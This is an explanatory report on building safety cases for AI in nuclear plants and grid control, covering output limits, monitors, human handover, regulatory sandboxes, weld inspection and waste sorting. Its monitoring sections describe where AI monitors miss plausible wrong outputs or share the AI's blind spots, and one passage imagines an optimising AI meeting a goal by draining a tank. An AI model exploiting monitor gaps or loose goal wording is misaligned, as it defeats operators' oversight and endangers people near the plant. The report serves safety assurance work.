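Suppose an AI sets the flow of cooling water through a heat exchanger, and mechanical stops on the valve keep the flow between 40 and 60 kilograms per second. The water must leave at no more than 60 °C. It takes 4.2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, so with the heat load in kilowatts:

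outlet temperature = inlet temperature + heat load ÷ (flow × 4.2)

The heat load never exceeds 5,000 kilowatts and the water enters at no more than 25 °C. The water gets hottest at the lowest flow, reaching 25 + 5,000 ÷ (40 × 4.2), or about 55 °C. Any higher flow gives cooler water, so this one calculation covers every number the AI might produce, and the engineers need to understand water and valves but not the AI.

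Now suppose the company also lets the AI warm the incoming water to as much as 35 °C by mixing in water that has already been through the exchanger. At a normal flow of 50 kilograms per second, 35 °C water leaves at about 59 °C, which is within the limit. The lowest flow was also within the limit with 25 °C water. But 35 °C water at the lowest flow leaves at about 65 °C, which is over the limit. An AI that learns to save pumping costs could well end up at that combination, since low flow and recirculated water may both be cheap.

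Adelard therefore requires the operator to show that every combination of permitted settings is safe. This takes one more calculation for two settings, but for ten, the upper and lower limits alone make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Checking those is enough only if the worst case always lies at a limit, as it does in this formula. Adelard thinks the argument is feasible only for simple outputs or for systems with physical constraints.

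The evidence for tolerance is therefore mostly conventional: the heat calculation, a measurement at the worst combination, tests of the stops, and maintenance records showing that nobody has moved them. The strongest defeater is an effect that the engineers left out. For example, if the same pipe also feeds a second heat exchanger, that exchanger gets less water and overheats when the AI opens its valve fully. The calculation for the first exchanger is still correct, but not every output is safe.

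### Showing that the AI is worth using

As in the transformer case, the valve stops would make a random number generator just as safe as the AI, so the operator must also show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller. It could run the two in alternate weeks and compare temperature swings, energy use and wear. Adelard doubts that a slight improvement on some inputs would satisfy ALARP, especially if the AI introduces new ways to fail. It considers AI particularly suitable for optimisation within a region already known to be safe.

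A chemical plant in Japan provides a real example of evidence on usefulness. The control-systems company Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would officially adopt a controller based on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from a score that rewards good results. The controller had directly controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for almost a year. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Yokogawa’s AI Is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant* also mentions a 35-day run. According to the companies' announcement, as republished by the website Jotup, the products met the required standard and the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Yokogawa's later page, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that the controller is still in use, on an operation that had been difficult to automate.

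This is fairly good evidence that the AI was worth using, although it comes from the companies that made and bought it. Manual control was a reasonable comparison for a process that had been hard to automate. A nuclear operator would still have to ask whether a modern conventional controller could achieve most of the same saving.

A year of operation is much weaker evidence of safety. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate and none occurs in T years, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ T a year. One year without a dangerous failure is therefore compatible with a rate of almost three a year, and supporting a claim of less than one in a thousand years would take about 3,000 years without a failure. Valve stops and a heat calculation are a far quicker way to support such a claim.

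### Protection: monitors and what they miss

Often no fixed limit on the AI's outputs can keep them all safe and still leave the AI useful. For example, an AI that controls the cooling of a storage tank may need to stop the flow for a while, but stopping it for too long would be dangerous. The operator can then claim that a monitor or a person will step in. This claim holds only if the monitor or person detects the danger in time, the plant has a safe state to move to, and the protection does not fail along with the AI.

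A monitor's job is to recognise when the system is getting close to danger. This is simpler than checking whether the AI has chosen the best action, which a monitor usually cannot do. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor. It had earlier included them in argument templates for autonomous vehicles, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl, the British defence laboratory.

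| Monitor | What it watches | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The AI's inputs and surroundings | Too little light for a camera; a sensor reading outside its normal range | An unusual combination of readings, each of them normal |
| Health | The AI's internal state, or how stable its answers are | An answer that flips when the input changes slightly | A wrong answer that stays the same |
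| Behaviour | The AI's outputs and their effects | A valve command or water temperature beyond its limit | A wrong but plausible output within the limits |

A simple light sensor can detect that a room is too dark for a camera. Detecting subtler differences between an image and the training images generally requires another learned model, which depends on the same training data and so may have the same blind spots. Adelard advises operators not to rely heavily on such learned detectors. Changing the surroundings is sometimes easier, for example by installing lamps so that the room is never too dark.

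Health monitors often use a confidence score. If an AI examines a camera image and reports "leak, 90 per cent", most people would expect nine out of ten such reports to be right. Adelard warns against this reading and against using such scores in any reliability calculation. One method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe shows why. The developers train a network to produce a prediction P and a confidence c together. During training they blend the prediction with the true answer T before they score it:

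blended answer = cP + (1 − c)T

A low c moves the blend towards the truth and so reduces the penalty for a poor prediction. The developers add a second penalty for low confidence so that c doesn't always fall to zero. Training then adjusts c to minimise the combined penalty.

Suppose the image does show a leak, so T = 1, and the network's prediction is P = 0.6. The blended answer is 1 − 0.4c. If both penalties are logarithmic, a common choice, the total is:

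−ln(1 − 0.4c) − w ln c

Here w is the weight the developers give to the second penalty. For this one image, the total is smallest when c = w ÷ [0.4(1 + w)]. With the same image and prediction, a weight of 0.1 gives a confidence of about 23 per cent, and a weight of 0.5 gives about 83 per cent. A real network learns from many images at once, so its scores would not follow this formula exactly, but they would still depend on the weight. Developers therefore have to run tests to find what score is too low to trust, and repeat them whenever the model changes.

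Another method makes small changes to the parts of an input that most affect the answer, then counts how often the answer stays the same. If 97 of 100 altered images still produce "no leak", the score is 97 per cent. The score measures stability, so a wrong answer can also score highly. For example, a model that was not trained on a certain kind of leak may classify it as a shadow in every version of the image.

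### How much room to give the AI

A behaviour monitor needs a boundary. Adelard distinguishes the safe region, in which the system causes no harm, from the effective region, in which the developer has evidence that the AI works. The operating envelope should lie inside both. The hazard analysis defines the safe region, and tests define the effective region, though less sharply because an AI can fail at odd points inside it.

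Suppose the storage tank is safe below 60 °C and tests show that the AI controls it well between 20 and 50 °C. With the flow stopped, the tank warms by half a degree a minute. Backup cooling takes ten minutes to work, during which the tank warms by 5 degrees, and the thermometer may read one degree too low. The monitor must therefore act by 60 − 5 − 1 = 54 °C, so the AI can still be used across its whole effective region of 20 to 50 °C. If the backup is instead a person who needs another twelve minutes to respond, the tank warms by a further 6 degrees and the monitor must act by 48 °C, which rules out the top 2 degrees of that region.

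A tighter boundary gives more time to recover but also causes more interventions. Bloomfield and colleagues list "overzealous guards" as a defeater, because frequent interventions can themselves make the wider system unsafe. If the tank's monitor keeps switching to full cooling unnecessarily, the pumps wear and operators may learn to ignore the alarm. A very tight boundary also removes most of the reason for having an AI, since a thermostat could do the job if the AI were only allowed to hold the tank at 30 °C.

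Sometimes the operator can avoid this trade-off by checking the AI's answer before using it. An AI might propose a sequence of steps for restarting a cooling system, and engineers could try the sequence on a simulation of the plant. Adelard points out that a very high failure rate is then acceptable. Even if 99 proposals out of 100 are bad, the engineers still get a good one, provided they can reliably identify it using the simulation. Checking answers first suits design and planning better than the control of a valve that must respond within seconds.

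### Handing over to a person

When a monitor detects trouble, something has to bring the plant back to safety. The recovery actions in the 2021 templates include correcting the AI's course, continuing at reduced speed or capability, pausing in a safe state and aborting the job. Bloomfield and colleagues use conventional software for these actions because engineers already know how to justify it. The tank has an easy safe state, full cooling. In other applications, the company chose an AI because no conventional system could do the work, so Adelard expects control to pass to a person.

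That person must realise that something is wrong, decide what to do and do it in time. Adelard distinguishes between controlling an error, explaining it and correcting the system so that the error does not recur. The distinction is useful because an operator can stop the harm before anyone understands the cause. So the tank's control panel should make it easy to disconnect the AI and start full cooling, and offer the diagnostic screens afterwards. Adelard also wants operators to be able to do the job by hand or with conventional tools, skills that fade if the AI does the job every day.

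For nuclear plants, Adelard considers it most realistic for a person to take part in all decisions or just the key ones, but accepts that this may be too slow where the AI has to decide rapidly. It also warns that companies may put a person beside an AI as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) warn that mistaken assumptions about how people will interact with such technology often lead to breakdowns. A written procedure is therefore poor evidence that a handover to a person works. Better evidence would come from unannounced drills with realistic faults, some on night shifts, that test whether the person can take over in the time the plant allows.

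Some systems have nobody to hand control to. A robot that loses radio contact inside a shielded room has to stay safe by itself, perhaps by stopping and lowering whatever it is carrying. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a University of York method in which a separate part of the safety case covers how the system stays safe outside its intended conditions when handing control back would be impracticable or unethical.

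The strongest defeater for protection is that the backup fails in the same situations as the AI. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 99.1 per cent of the time. But if all five learned from data that lacked a certain object, they may all miss it, and then taking a majority vote doesn't help. A monitor that shares a faulty thermometer with the AI has the same weakness. People are not fully independent either, because a handover tends to come when the plant is doing something unusual, which is when the operator has had least practice. The operator of the tank would need evidence about joint failures, for example from a test that feeds false readings to the AI and checks that a monitor with its own thermometer still acts.

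### Trade-off: the AI removes a larger risk

If neither tolerance nor protection covers a hazard, the operator can argue that the plant is safer with the AI than without it. Adelard considers three sorts of benefit. The AI may do something that was not practicable before, do an existing job better, or take over a job that is dangerous for people. The operator has to show that the AI removes the old risk, that the new risk is smaller and tolerable, and that no reasonably practicable alternative would be safer.

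Suppose workers inspect a radioactive area 200 times a year and receive a dose of 0.1 millisieverts per visit, for a total of 20 millisieverts a year across the workforce. A robot guided by AI could make the visits instead, but each time it gets stuck, a worker has to go further in to fetch it and receives 5 millisieverts. If it gets stuck on 1 per cent of visits, there are two retrievals a year and the total dose falls to 10 millisieverts. If it gets stuck on 5 per cent, there are ten retrievals and the total rises to 50. The robot therefore reduces the total dose only if it gets stuck on fewer than 2 per cent of visits (0.1 ÷ 5).

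Adelard argues that the trade-off fails if recovering from the AI's mistakes is far more dangerous than the original job. ALARP also requires the company to reduce risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable. For example, if a cheap cable would let workers at the doorway pull the robot out, the company must fit it even if the robot already halves the dose.

The operator needs dose records for the existing inspections, which a plant would normally have, and trials to find out how often the robot gets stuck. The operator also needs to compare the robot with one that a person steers remotely. If the remotely steered robot would reduce the dose as much, the benefit comes from using a robot and does not justify the AI.

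The strongest defeater for the trade-off argument is that nobody knows the AI's failure rate well enough. The argument depends on that rate, unlike the tolerance argument, which holds at any rate. The problem is more serious when a failure would do more harm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot gets stuck on less than 2 per cent of visits, the company needs 149 successful visits in a row, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. That is practicable if the trial conditions match the real ones. If a failure could release radioactive material and the acceptable rate were one in a million visits, the company would need about three million. The trade-off argument therefore works best where failures do little harm, and Adelard's willingness to consider it for safety-critical functions looks optimistic unless the case rests mainly on the other two claims.

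The comparison is harder when the number of machines changes. Replacing one large vehicle with ten small ones reduces the harm from a single crash, but if all ten run the same model, one fault may affect them all. Developers can train each copy slightly differently, but they would then need to test each version separately.

The AI can also help without having any authority. It might check an operator's decisions and raise an alert when its own result differs, while the operator still makes the final decision. This could catch mistakes in monotonous work, but operators may check less carefully themselves if they start to assume that the AI will catch everything.

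### Systems that plan for themselves or keep learning

All three claims are hard to support for a fully autonomous AI. Its actions are hard to list and monitor, which undermines the first two claims, and the third needs a credible failure rate, which nobody can give. People also have to state the AI's goals in general terms, and they may leave out something that any human reader would take for granted. For example, the goal "Keep the tank below 60 °C using as little electricity as possible" does not forbid draining the tank.

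Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the companion to the main report, is a little less strict than the main report, which requires every possible behaviour to be safe. In its example, a fully autonomous AI has a safe state, and a simpler model that people can understand checks each of the AI's decisions and can veto it. The veto would be useful only if the simpler model could recognise a dangerous plan, and Adelard recommends research into whether it can.

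If an AI keeps learning after installation, the operator would have to show that every future version of it is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases and would confine continuous learning to systems that can tolerate any future behaviour by the AI. The single-valve controller would qualify, since its safety case depends on the valve stops. The company would still need to keep checking that the AI was worth using, because an earlier comparison with a conventional controller would apply to a version no longer in use.

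Other researchers are trying to extend the assurance methods. McDermid and colleagues think engineers can realistically look for an autonomous system's hazards only one scenario at a time, which leaves open whether the scenarios are sufficient. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which set out what affects what. They argue that such models allow more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. For the heat exchanger, a causal model would include the shared pipe and show that opening one valve takes water from another exchanger. Such a model could add a systematic way to look for effects that the engineers left out, which Adelard's framework lacks, but it would not reveal a pipe that nobody had put in the model.

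Burton and colleagues want to bring the assurance of autonomous AI closer to that of conventional safety-critical systems, whereas Adelard mostly looks for ways to manage without that level of confidence in the AI. The two approaches are compatible. Burton and colleagues also expect some uncertainty to remain however good the methods become, and they want it stated openly in the safety case, which should be revised repeatedly.

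### The route map and the missing research

In April 2024 ONR reported that no AI had yet delivered critical safety or security functions in the British civil nuclear sector. Adelard proposes starting with simple, less critical uses and applying what the industry learns to harder ones.

| Stage | Examples | What the case mainly has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting when parts need maintenance; drawing operators' attention to important alarms | Failures of the AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
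| Some safety risk, easy to limit | Control within hard limits; an AI that shuts equipment down, with a conventional backup | Limits and monitors deal with the failures |
| Some safety risk, hard to limit | A neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto | The plant has a safe state, or the consequences are small enough to tolerate |
| Safety-critical, with tight restrictions | No specific example | The AI reduces risk overall and the remaining risk is ALARP |

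The route map also grades systems by how much a failure would affect safety functions and how easily anyone would notice it. If the effect would be minor, the AI rates as low risk when its failures are easy to detect and medium when they are not. If the effect would be significant, the corresponding ratings are medium and high. Adelard leaves out how often the AI fails, because this may be hard to determine, so an AI that fails every day can get the same grade as one that fails once in ten years. The grades therefore do not measure risk, though they can help a regulator decide which cases to examine most closely.

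Adelard divides the work into three overlapping phases. Identifying the gaps should take one to two years, the first systems with modest safety roles should follow within five years, and more critical uses, including in control rooms, would come in three to ten years. Adelard drew up the original route map in 2021, and in 2026 it judged the industry to be "still in the early stages of Phase 1". It lists slow regulation, a shortage of experts, incidents elsewhere that damage confidence in AI, and the cost of assurance compared with conventional technology as possible obstacles.

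The two reports recommend eleven areas of research. The most basic is a survey of what nuclear companies want to use AI for. Another is a set of industry principles, each broken down into claims and supporting evidence, because existing lists of principles such as "transparency" and "accountability" rarely include guidance on applying them to a particular machine. Adelard also wants a catalogue of the ways AI goes wrong, for use in hazard analysis. Engineers already examine a pipe by asking what happens if there is "more" or "less" flow, but they have no agreed list of such prompts for a model that invents a reading or slowly becomes less accurate.

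Several of the other areas concern evidence that the three claims already depend on. They include what a monitor for an autonomous system must do, how operators can detect an AI's errors, how risks change as the system changes, and what testing can and cannot establish. An operator that wants to claim protection today would have to answer most of these questions for its own plant. ONR (2026) was more encouraging in May, after trying out regulatory approaches with industry. It concluded that companies could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses under the existing rules, and was finalising a handbook for future trials.

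## Mock safety cases for a glovebox robot, weld inspection and nuclear waste sorting

ONR reached that conclusion through a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a regulator and several companies work out together how to show that a new technology is safe, before any company applies to use it. A separate team of inspectors judges any later application, so participants can discuss unfinished ideas freely. ONR ran its first AI sandbox with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes this pilot as the first in nuclear regulation anywhere and puts the government grant at £170,950. The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026.

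Both sandboxes followed much the same steps. The participants agreed on a short statement of what the AI would do and why it might help. Someone then drafted a mock case, which is an assurance case with the claims in place but most of the evidence missing. In a short workshop, the group criticised both documents and picked the hardest topics. Specialists discussed those topics in longer sessions, asking what evidence each claim needed and whether anybody could realistically get it. In 2023 Adelard drafted the mock case with funding from an industry forum.

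### A robot in a glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed container in which technicians handle radioactive material through gloves fixed to the wall. The 2023 group considered using robot arms instead. In one version, a person steers the arms and the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent a collision. In the other, the AI does the whole job while a person supervises from a distance. The main hazards are a leak and injury to the operator. The group found the original proposal, which was only to "optimise robotic movements", too vague and too easy.

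The mock case's top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Four subclaims supported it, according to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. The participants listed possible evidence without attaching it to particular claims, but most of it fits under one of the four subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence proposed | Difficulties raised |
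|---|---|---|
| The requirements for safety, security and the environment are sufficiently defined | Hazard identification; a study of how the robot arm can fail | AI can fail in more ways than ordinary equipment; an AI that optimises for a goal may have unintended effects |
| A system that meets the requirements is acceptable | A comparison with other ways of doing the job | The benefit over conventional technology has to be clear from the outset |
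| The system meets the requirements at the start | The strength of the glovebox against the greatest force the arms can exert; tests with known inputs and expected outputs; a safe state; responses to alarms | Nobody can give the AI a reliability figure; tests at the factory may not hold on site |
| The system will go on meeting them | Monitoring for drift; control of changes to the model and its training data | Motors age and lighting changes; good practice for maintaining AI may not exist |

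The group spent one of its four detailed sessions on the reliability figure. It did not think that anyone could currently quantify the AI component's reliability, and worried that trying would encourage the wrong behaviour. People had already tried and failed to give AI a "safety integrity level", the grade that engineers assign to conventional safety equipment. Where a failure would have serious consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise companies to assume that the AI's probability of failure is 1.

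Assuming that the AI always fails raises the estimated risk considerably. Suppose the wall gives way in one out of every 10,000 collisions with the arm, causing a leak. A company that claimed one collision per 100 jobs would estimate one leak per million jobs. If it must assume a collision on every job, the estimate rises to one leak per 10,000 jobs, and the company has to make up the hundredfold difference with better hardware.

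The group's main proposed design change for autonomous operation was therefore to replace the glovebox with a containment that can withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault, or to fit a weaker arm. This is a tolerance claim, and it covers only breaches of the containment wall. For other faults, the group wanted conventional equipment to check each movement and an automatic safe state that gives the operator time to think. It also recommended locking the algorithm because it shared Adelard's doubts about continuous learning.

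Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, describe a more detailed safety case they were preparing for the same sandbox. They took a real glovebox with two robot arms and imagined adding an AI to it. At each point where the AI would make a decision, they compared the actual state of the glovebox with the state the AI had inferred, and looked for harm where the two differed. For example, the arm may carry an object towards its own mounting frame and fail to stop. The collision could damage the frame and breach the containment, so they required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. In another scenario, the arm grips a radioactive object with the wrong tool and spreads contamination inside the box, which a stronger wall would not prevent.

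Mulvana and colleagues had cut the work down to four tasks, but it was still about 40 per cent complete when they described it. The method gave no guidance on checking whether the list of hazards was complete, so they relied on peer review. They expect a safety case for AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance, at least at first. They also found that fixed-rule automation could easily replace the AI in a significant number of decisions. An operator who has to justify the AI under ALARP would need to address that finding first.

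### Deciding which parts of a plant to inspect

The other application in 2023 was an AI that uses plant data to help decide which structures need inspection for defects. Human inspectors, helped by modelling, detect about 90 per cent of defects. The AI could recommend extra inspections, or it could rule some out, which would save effort and reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. Ruling out inspections is much riskier, because inspectors won't discover the AI's mistake about a component they never check.

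The group therefore proposed introducing the AI in steps, starting with equipment that has no safety role, where its output would be one more input for the expert panel that makes the decisions. Later the AI might make decisions that people can review, and eventually it might use continuous monitoring to make decisions that nobody reviews. One suggestion was for a panel member to represent the AI in the discussion. Users should distrust the AI at first, though the group expected that users might one day have to justify overruling it.

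ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument for the components most important to safety. Even for less important components, the evidence may become outdated because the industry's attitude to defects changes over time. Engineers may come to tolerate a crack in a graphite block that they would once have rejected, but a model trained on their earlier decisions would still apply the old standard.

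### Weld radiographs

The second sandbox looked at applications in more detail, but at simpler AI. All the models analyse images, learn from labelled examples, do a single task and stop learning before anyone uses them. The findings in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) are therefore of little use for judging language models or AI that controls equipment, and ONR states that they are not a formal regulatory position. On limited information, ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with the existing rules, which is a weaker conclusion than finding them safe. The project was also not neutral about the technology, since its funding bid, ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), gives faster deployment and a gradual move to higher autonomy as its two aims.

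Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed the first application, in which AI would screen radiographs of welds. These are X-ray or gamma-ray pictures that trained radiographers check for pores, wormholes (long gas cavities) and places where the metal did not fuse. One model would separate films with defects from clear ones, and another would identify which defects need action. The radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. ONR estimates the benefit at around £20 million for a typical new power station.

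The target is a 90 per cent probability of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95 per cent confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. In an invented example to show what happens to the other 10 per cent of defects, the AI wrongly flags one sound film in ten, and the radiographer samples one cleared film in ten.

| Films | Number | With an actionable defect |
|---|---|---|
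| All films | 1,000 | 20 |
| Flagged by the AI, all reviewed | 116 | 18 |
| Cleared by the AI | 884 | 2 |
| Cleared, then sampled | 88 | 0.2 on average |

Each of the two missed defects has a 90 per cent chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that both stay out is about 0.9², or 81 per cent. In that case, the radiographer finds nothing wrong with the sample and two bad welds go into the plant.

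A clean sample is also poor evidence about the AI. If the AI had missed 28 defects, a one-in-ten sample would still have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample of 88 films therefore supports only the claim that fewer than about 29 defects remain among the cleared films, but all 1,000 films contain only 20. Sampling at this rate may catch a model that has failed completely, but it cannot confirm the detection rate.

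A detection test can do that. *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, from the standards body ASTM, explains that an inspector who finds 29 defects out of 29 has met the 90 per cent target with 95 per cent confidence, because an inspector whose detection rate was below 90 per cent would find all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time. An inspector who misses one needs 45 out of 46. The defects must all be of the same type and size. Otherwise, the AI could find all 18 pores in the example, miss both wormholes and still score 90 per cent. Testing pores, wormholes and lack of fusion separately, at one size each, takes at least 87 defects.

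The company also needs to know how often its welds have actionable defects. At 2 per cent, an AI that detects 90 per cent of them misses about two per 1,000 films. If a faulty batch of welding wire raised the rate to 10 per cent, the same AI would miss about ten, with no change in its test score. The company would get the usual rate from records of earlier welds, and a sudden rise in flagged films would be a reason to return to full review.

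Radiographers could also read every film the AI clears for an initial period. If they found no missed defect in 3,000 films, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared films shows a defect that a radiographer would see. Radiographers miss defects too, perhaps the same faint ones as the AI, so some of these welds should also have an ultrasonic inspection. ONR expects other independent layers of protection behind the radiographs, and how reliable the AI must be shown to be depends on how good those layers are.

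### Missed defects, false alarms and scarce data

A developer can usually make the AI miss fewer defects by letting it flag more films. If a more cautious setting finds 19 of the 20 defects but flags 30 per cent of the sound films, the radiographer reads 382 films, including the sample, instead of 204. Reading the 178 extra films leads to one more detected defect. ASTM's (2021) guide to software that helps people find defects in radiographs treats a false alarm as less critical than a miss, because a miss lets a bad part into service. But false alarms take up the time that the AI was bought to save. ONR wants companies to decide how to balance misses against false alarms when they write the requirements.

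The weld developers cannot yet measure how often their AI flags a sound weld, because they train and test their models only on images that contain defects. Such a test shows how many defects the AI misses, but an AI that flagged every film would get full marks. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) make this point about inspection in general in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, and the NASA standard they discuss also requires inspectors to establish the rate of false calls. The weld developers could measure that rate fairly easily, as films of sound welds are plentiful.

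Films of bad welds are scarce, which ONR attributes to high-quality manufacturing that produces few defects. Defects are also hard to make on purpose. Koshti and colleagues wrote their guidebook because many NASA projects struggled to produce even 29 simulated flaws. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic data at the outset. *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* describes data augmentation, which produces many training images from a few real flaws, as the key technique behind recent progress in detecting flaws. Augmentation is more questionable for testing, because 29 altered copies of one crack are not 29 independent chances to find a crack, so the calculation behind "29 out of 29" no longer holds.

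AI systems can still be approved for nuclear inspection. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* reports that a Swedish qualification body approved one for ultrasonic inspection of parts of a reactor vessel's head, and that inspectors then used it at the Ringhals nuclear plant.

### Sorting nuclear waste

Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which are dismantling old nuclear sites, brought the second application. Intermediate-level waste costs more to store and dispose of than low-level waste. Sorting a mixture by hand is slow and hazardous, so the sites now treat all of it as intermediate-level, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns them. The Authority expects automated sorting to save hundreds of millions of pounds. The hazard is that automated sorting could put intermediate-level waste in with the low-level waste.

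One proposed AI would pick out specific items by sight, and a separate gamma detector without AI would then check their radioactivity. According to ONR, the AI's current detection rate is about 80 per cent. People now do this job with careful inspection and gamma checks, and have misplaced nothing. The companies want to keep that record while sorting faster.

Whether 80 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to the items the AI misses. If a batch contains 50 of the more radioactive items, the AI finds 40 and misses ten. A gamma check on the 40 won't catch the other ten. Missing them is harmless if everything unrecognised goes to intermediate-level storage by default, where a mistake only costs money. If unrecognised items are treated as low-level waste, the gamma detector has to check them too, and the safety case then depends on the detector.

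A mock case that relies on a gamma check needs evidence that the detector works. In April 2010 Sellafield sent four bags of radioactive waste to an ordinary landfill site, according to BBC News' *Sellafield fined for sending radioactive waste to wrong site*. No AI was involved. Someone had configured a new monitor wrongly, and it passed the bags as general waste, according to ONR's *Sellafield fined after incorrect disposal of radioactive waste* (2013). Sellafield recovered the bags and nobody found any harm, but the court fined the company £700,000. The mock case should include a misconfigured detector as a defeater and answer it partly with a test using sources of known strength.

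ONR advises operators who are unsure of the AI to begin with strict controls, then relax those that prove unnecessary as operating data accumulate. For instance, an operator might check every item that the AI sends to low-level waste. As with the films, 3,000 items with no mistake would support a claim that the AI misplaces fewer than one in 1,000. That would hardly be enough for a site that sorts 50,000 items a year, because without the check it might still misplace nearly 50 of them. The result also applies only to the kind of waste sorted so far, and another vault may hold something different. Once the operator checks only one item in ten, it will need about ten times as many items to notice a new fault, which is a reason to keep the equipment for full checks in place.

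The NDA's own project follows this order. The contractors have until August 2027 to build and run a complete sorting system without radioactive material, before a demonstration with real waste at the former Oldbury power station. The first phase can show, without putting anyone at risk, how often the system misidentifies objects, although mock waste may well be cleaner and more uniform than waste from a decades-old vault.

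### Changes, suppliers and lost skills

ONR wants companies to have a method for judging whether a change, such as a new camera or a gradual shift in the waste, affects the inputs, the quality of the data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. It does not think every change requires complete revalidation. This is consistent with Adelard's stricter view of retraining if a company uses this quicker assessment only for changes around the model and repeats all the tests when it retrains the model.

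Moving a model to a new use counts as a large change. The 2023 advice was to assume that the existing training data are no longer adequate unless someone shows otherwise. A model trained on submarine welds might have to assess thicker steel or different film at a power station. In 2026 ONR added that the company must reassess the assurance case and revalidate the model, but that general lessons from the first use can speed up the second. Those lessons are less useful if people will depend on the AI more than before.

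Revalidation is harder when another company owns the model. ONR expects a nuclear operator to be an "intelligent customer", one that understands what it is buying well enough to judge whether the product is adequate and how it can fail. ONR accepts that the necessary expertise is currently scarce in the nuclear sector. The operator can delegate work to a supplier but remains legally accountable. Suppliers may want to keep their training data and methods secret as intellectual property, and ONR advises operators to address evidence and updates early in negotiations. An operator that first asks for test data after signing the contract has little leverage to get it.

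An independent test can make up for some of the vendor's secrecy. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* describes how an American national laboratory ran its own ultrasonic weld data through two versions of a vendor's model, supplied in April and July 2025. A senior inspector then compared each result with the known condition of the weld. An operator can do this without the vendor's code, but needs a set of welds that the vendor has never seen and has to repeat the test for each version, which here would have meant twice in about three months.

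The operator also needs people who can still do the work without the AI. ONR wants safety cases to consider how reliance on AI will affect staff skills over the long term, particularly where a person makes the final decision or has to take over when the AI is unavailable. In the weld example, the radiographer goes from reading 1,000 films to 204, and more than half of those arrive marked as suspect. New radiographers would get little practice at finding a faint defect in an unmarked film, which the sampling requires them to do. PNNL (2025), the American laboratory that tested the vendor's model, warns of a possible shortage of certified inspection analysts. A shortage would make the AI more attractive and the remaining experts harder to replace. A company could set aside some complete batches for people to read unaided, with a few known defects mixed in. It would lose a little of the time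 saved, but it could regularly measure whether its radiographers can still find what the AI misses.

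## AI that reconfigures the electricity grid

Grid operators may have only minutes to relieve an overloaded line, so they have less time to check an AI's advice than a radiographer who can look again at the film of a weld. Any switching they do also changes the flow on other lines. Control rooms so far use AI mostly for advice on this task, but researchers are testing agents that could do the switching themselves.

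### Moving power by switching substations

Electricity spreads over every available route, so operators cannot send it down a line of their choice, but they can change the routes. Inside a large substation, lines connect to thick metal conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to the next. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two junctions, which changes how power divides among the surrounding lines.

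Operators mostly reconfigure the grid to satisfy the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line or a transformer. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 60 megawatts each. Both are within their limits, but the grid breaks the rule because if one line failed, the other would have to carry 120. If opening a coupler moves 30 megawatts onto a longer route, the two lines carry 45 each, and if one fails, the other carries at most 90.

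The usual alternative is redispatch, which means paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more. Switching costs very little by comparison. But a badly chosen split can, for example, leave a town on a busbar with a single line, so that one failure cuts it off.

Planning grid configurations is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) counted 252,094 different arrangements for one day on part of the Dutch grid, with up to 39,180 available in a single hour. A plan has to pick one arrangement for every hour, and each one it picks has to satisfy the N-1 rule.

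### What control rooms use now

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has a decision aid called GridOptions in its control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version that covers nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid. The full method starts with a fast, simplified calculation of the power flows for every permitted arrangement. Software then searches for good sequences and narrows them to 20 or 30 plans for the next day. The simulator that operators already use does a complete calculation for each of these plans, including the N-1 check. An operator compares the plans in a table and decides whether to use one.

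The complete search took too long, and operators would have struggled to understand a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening, so TenneT first deployed a fixed shortlist of plans. The simulator rechecks the shortlist for each new day, and staff revise it perhaps once a month. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

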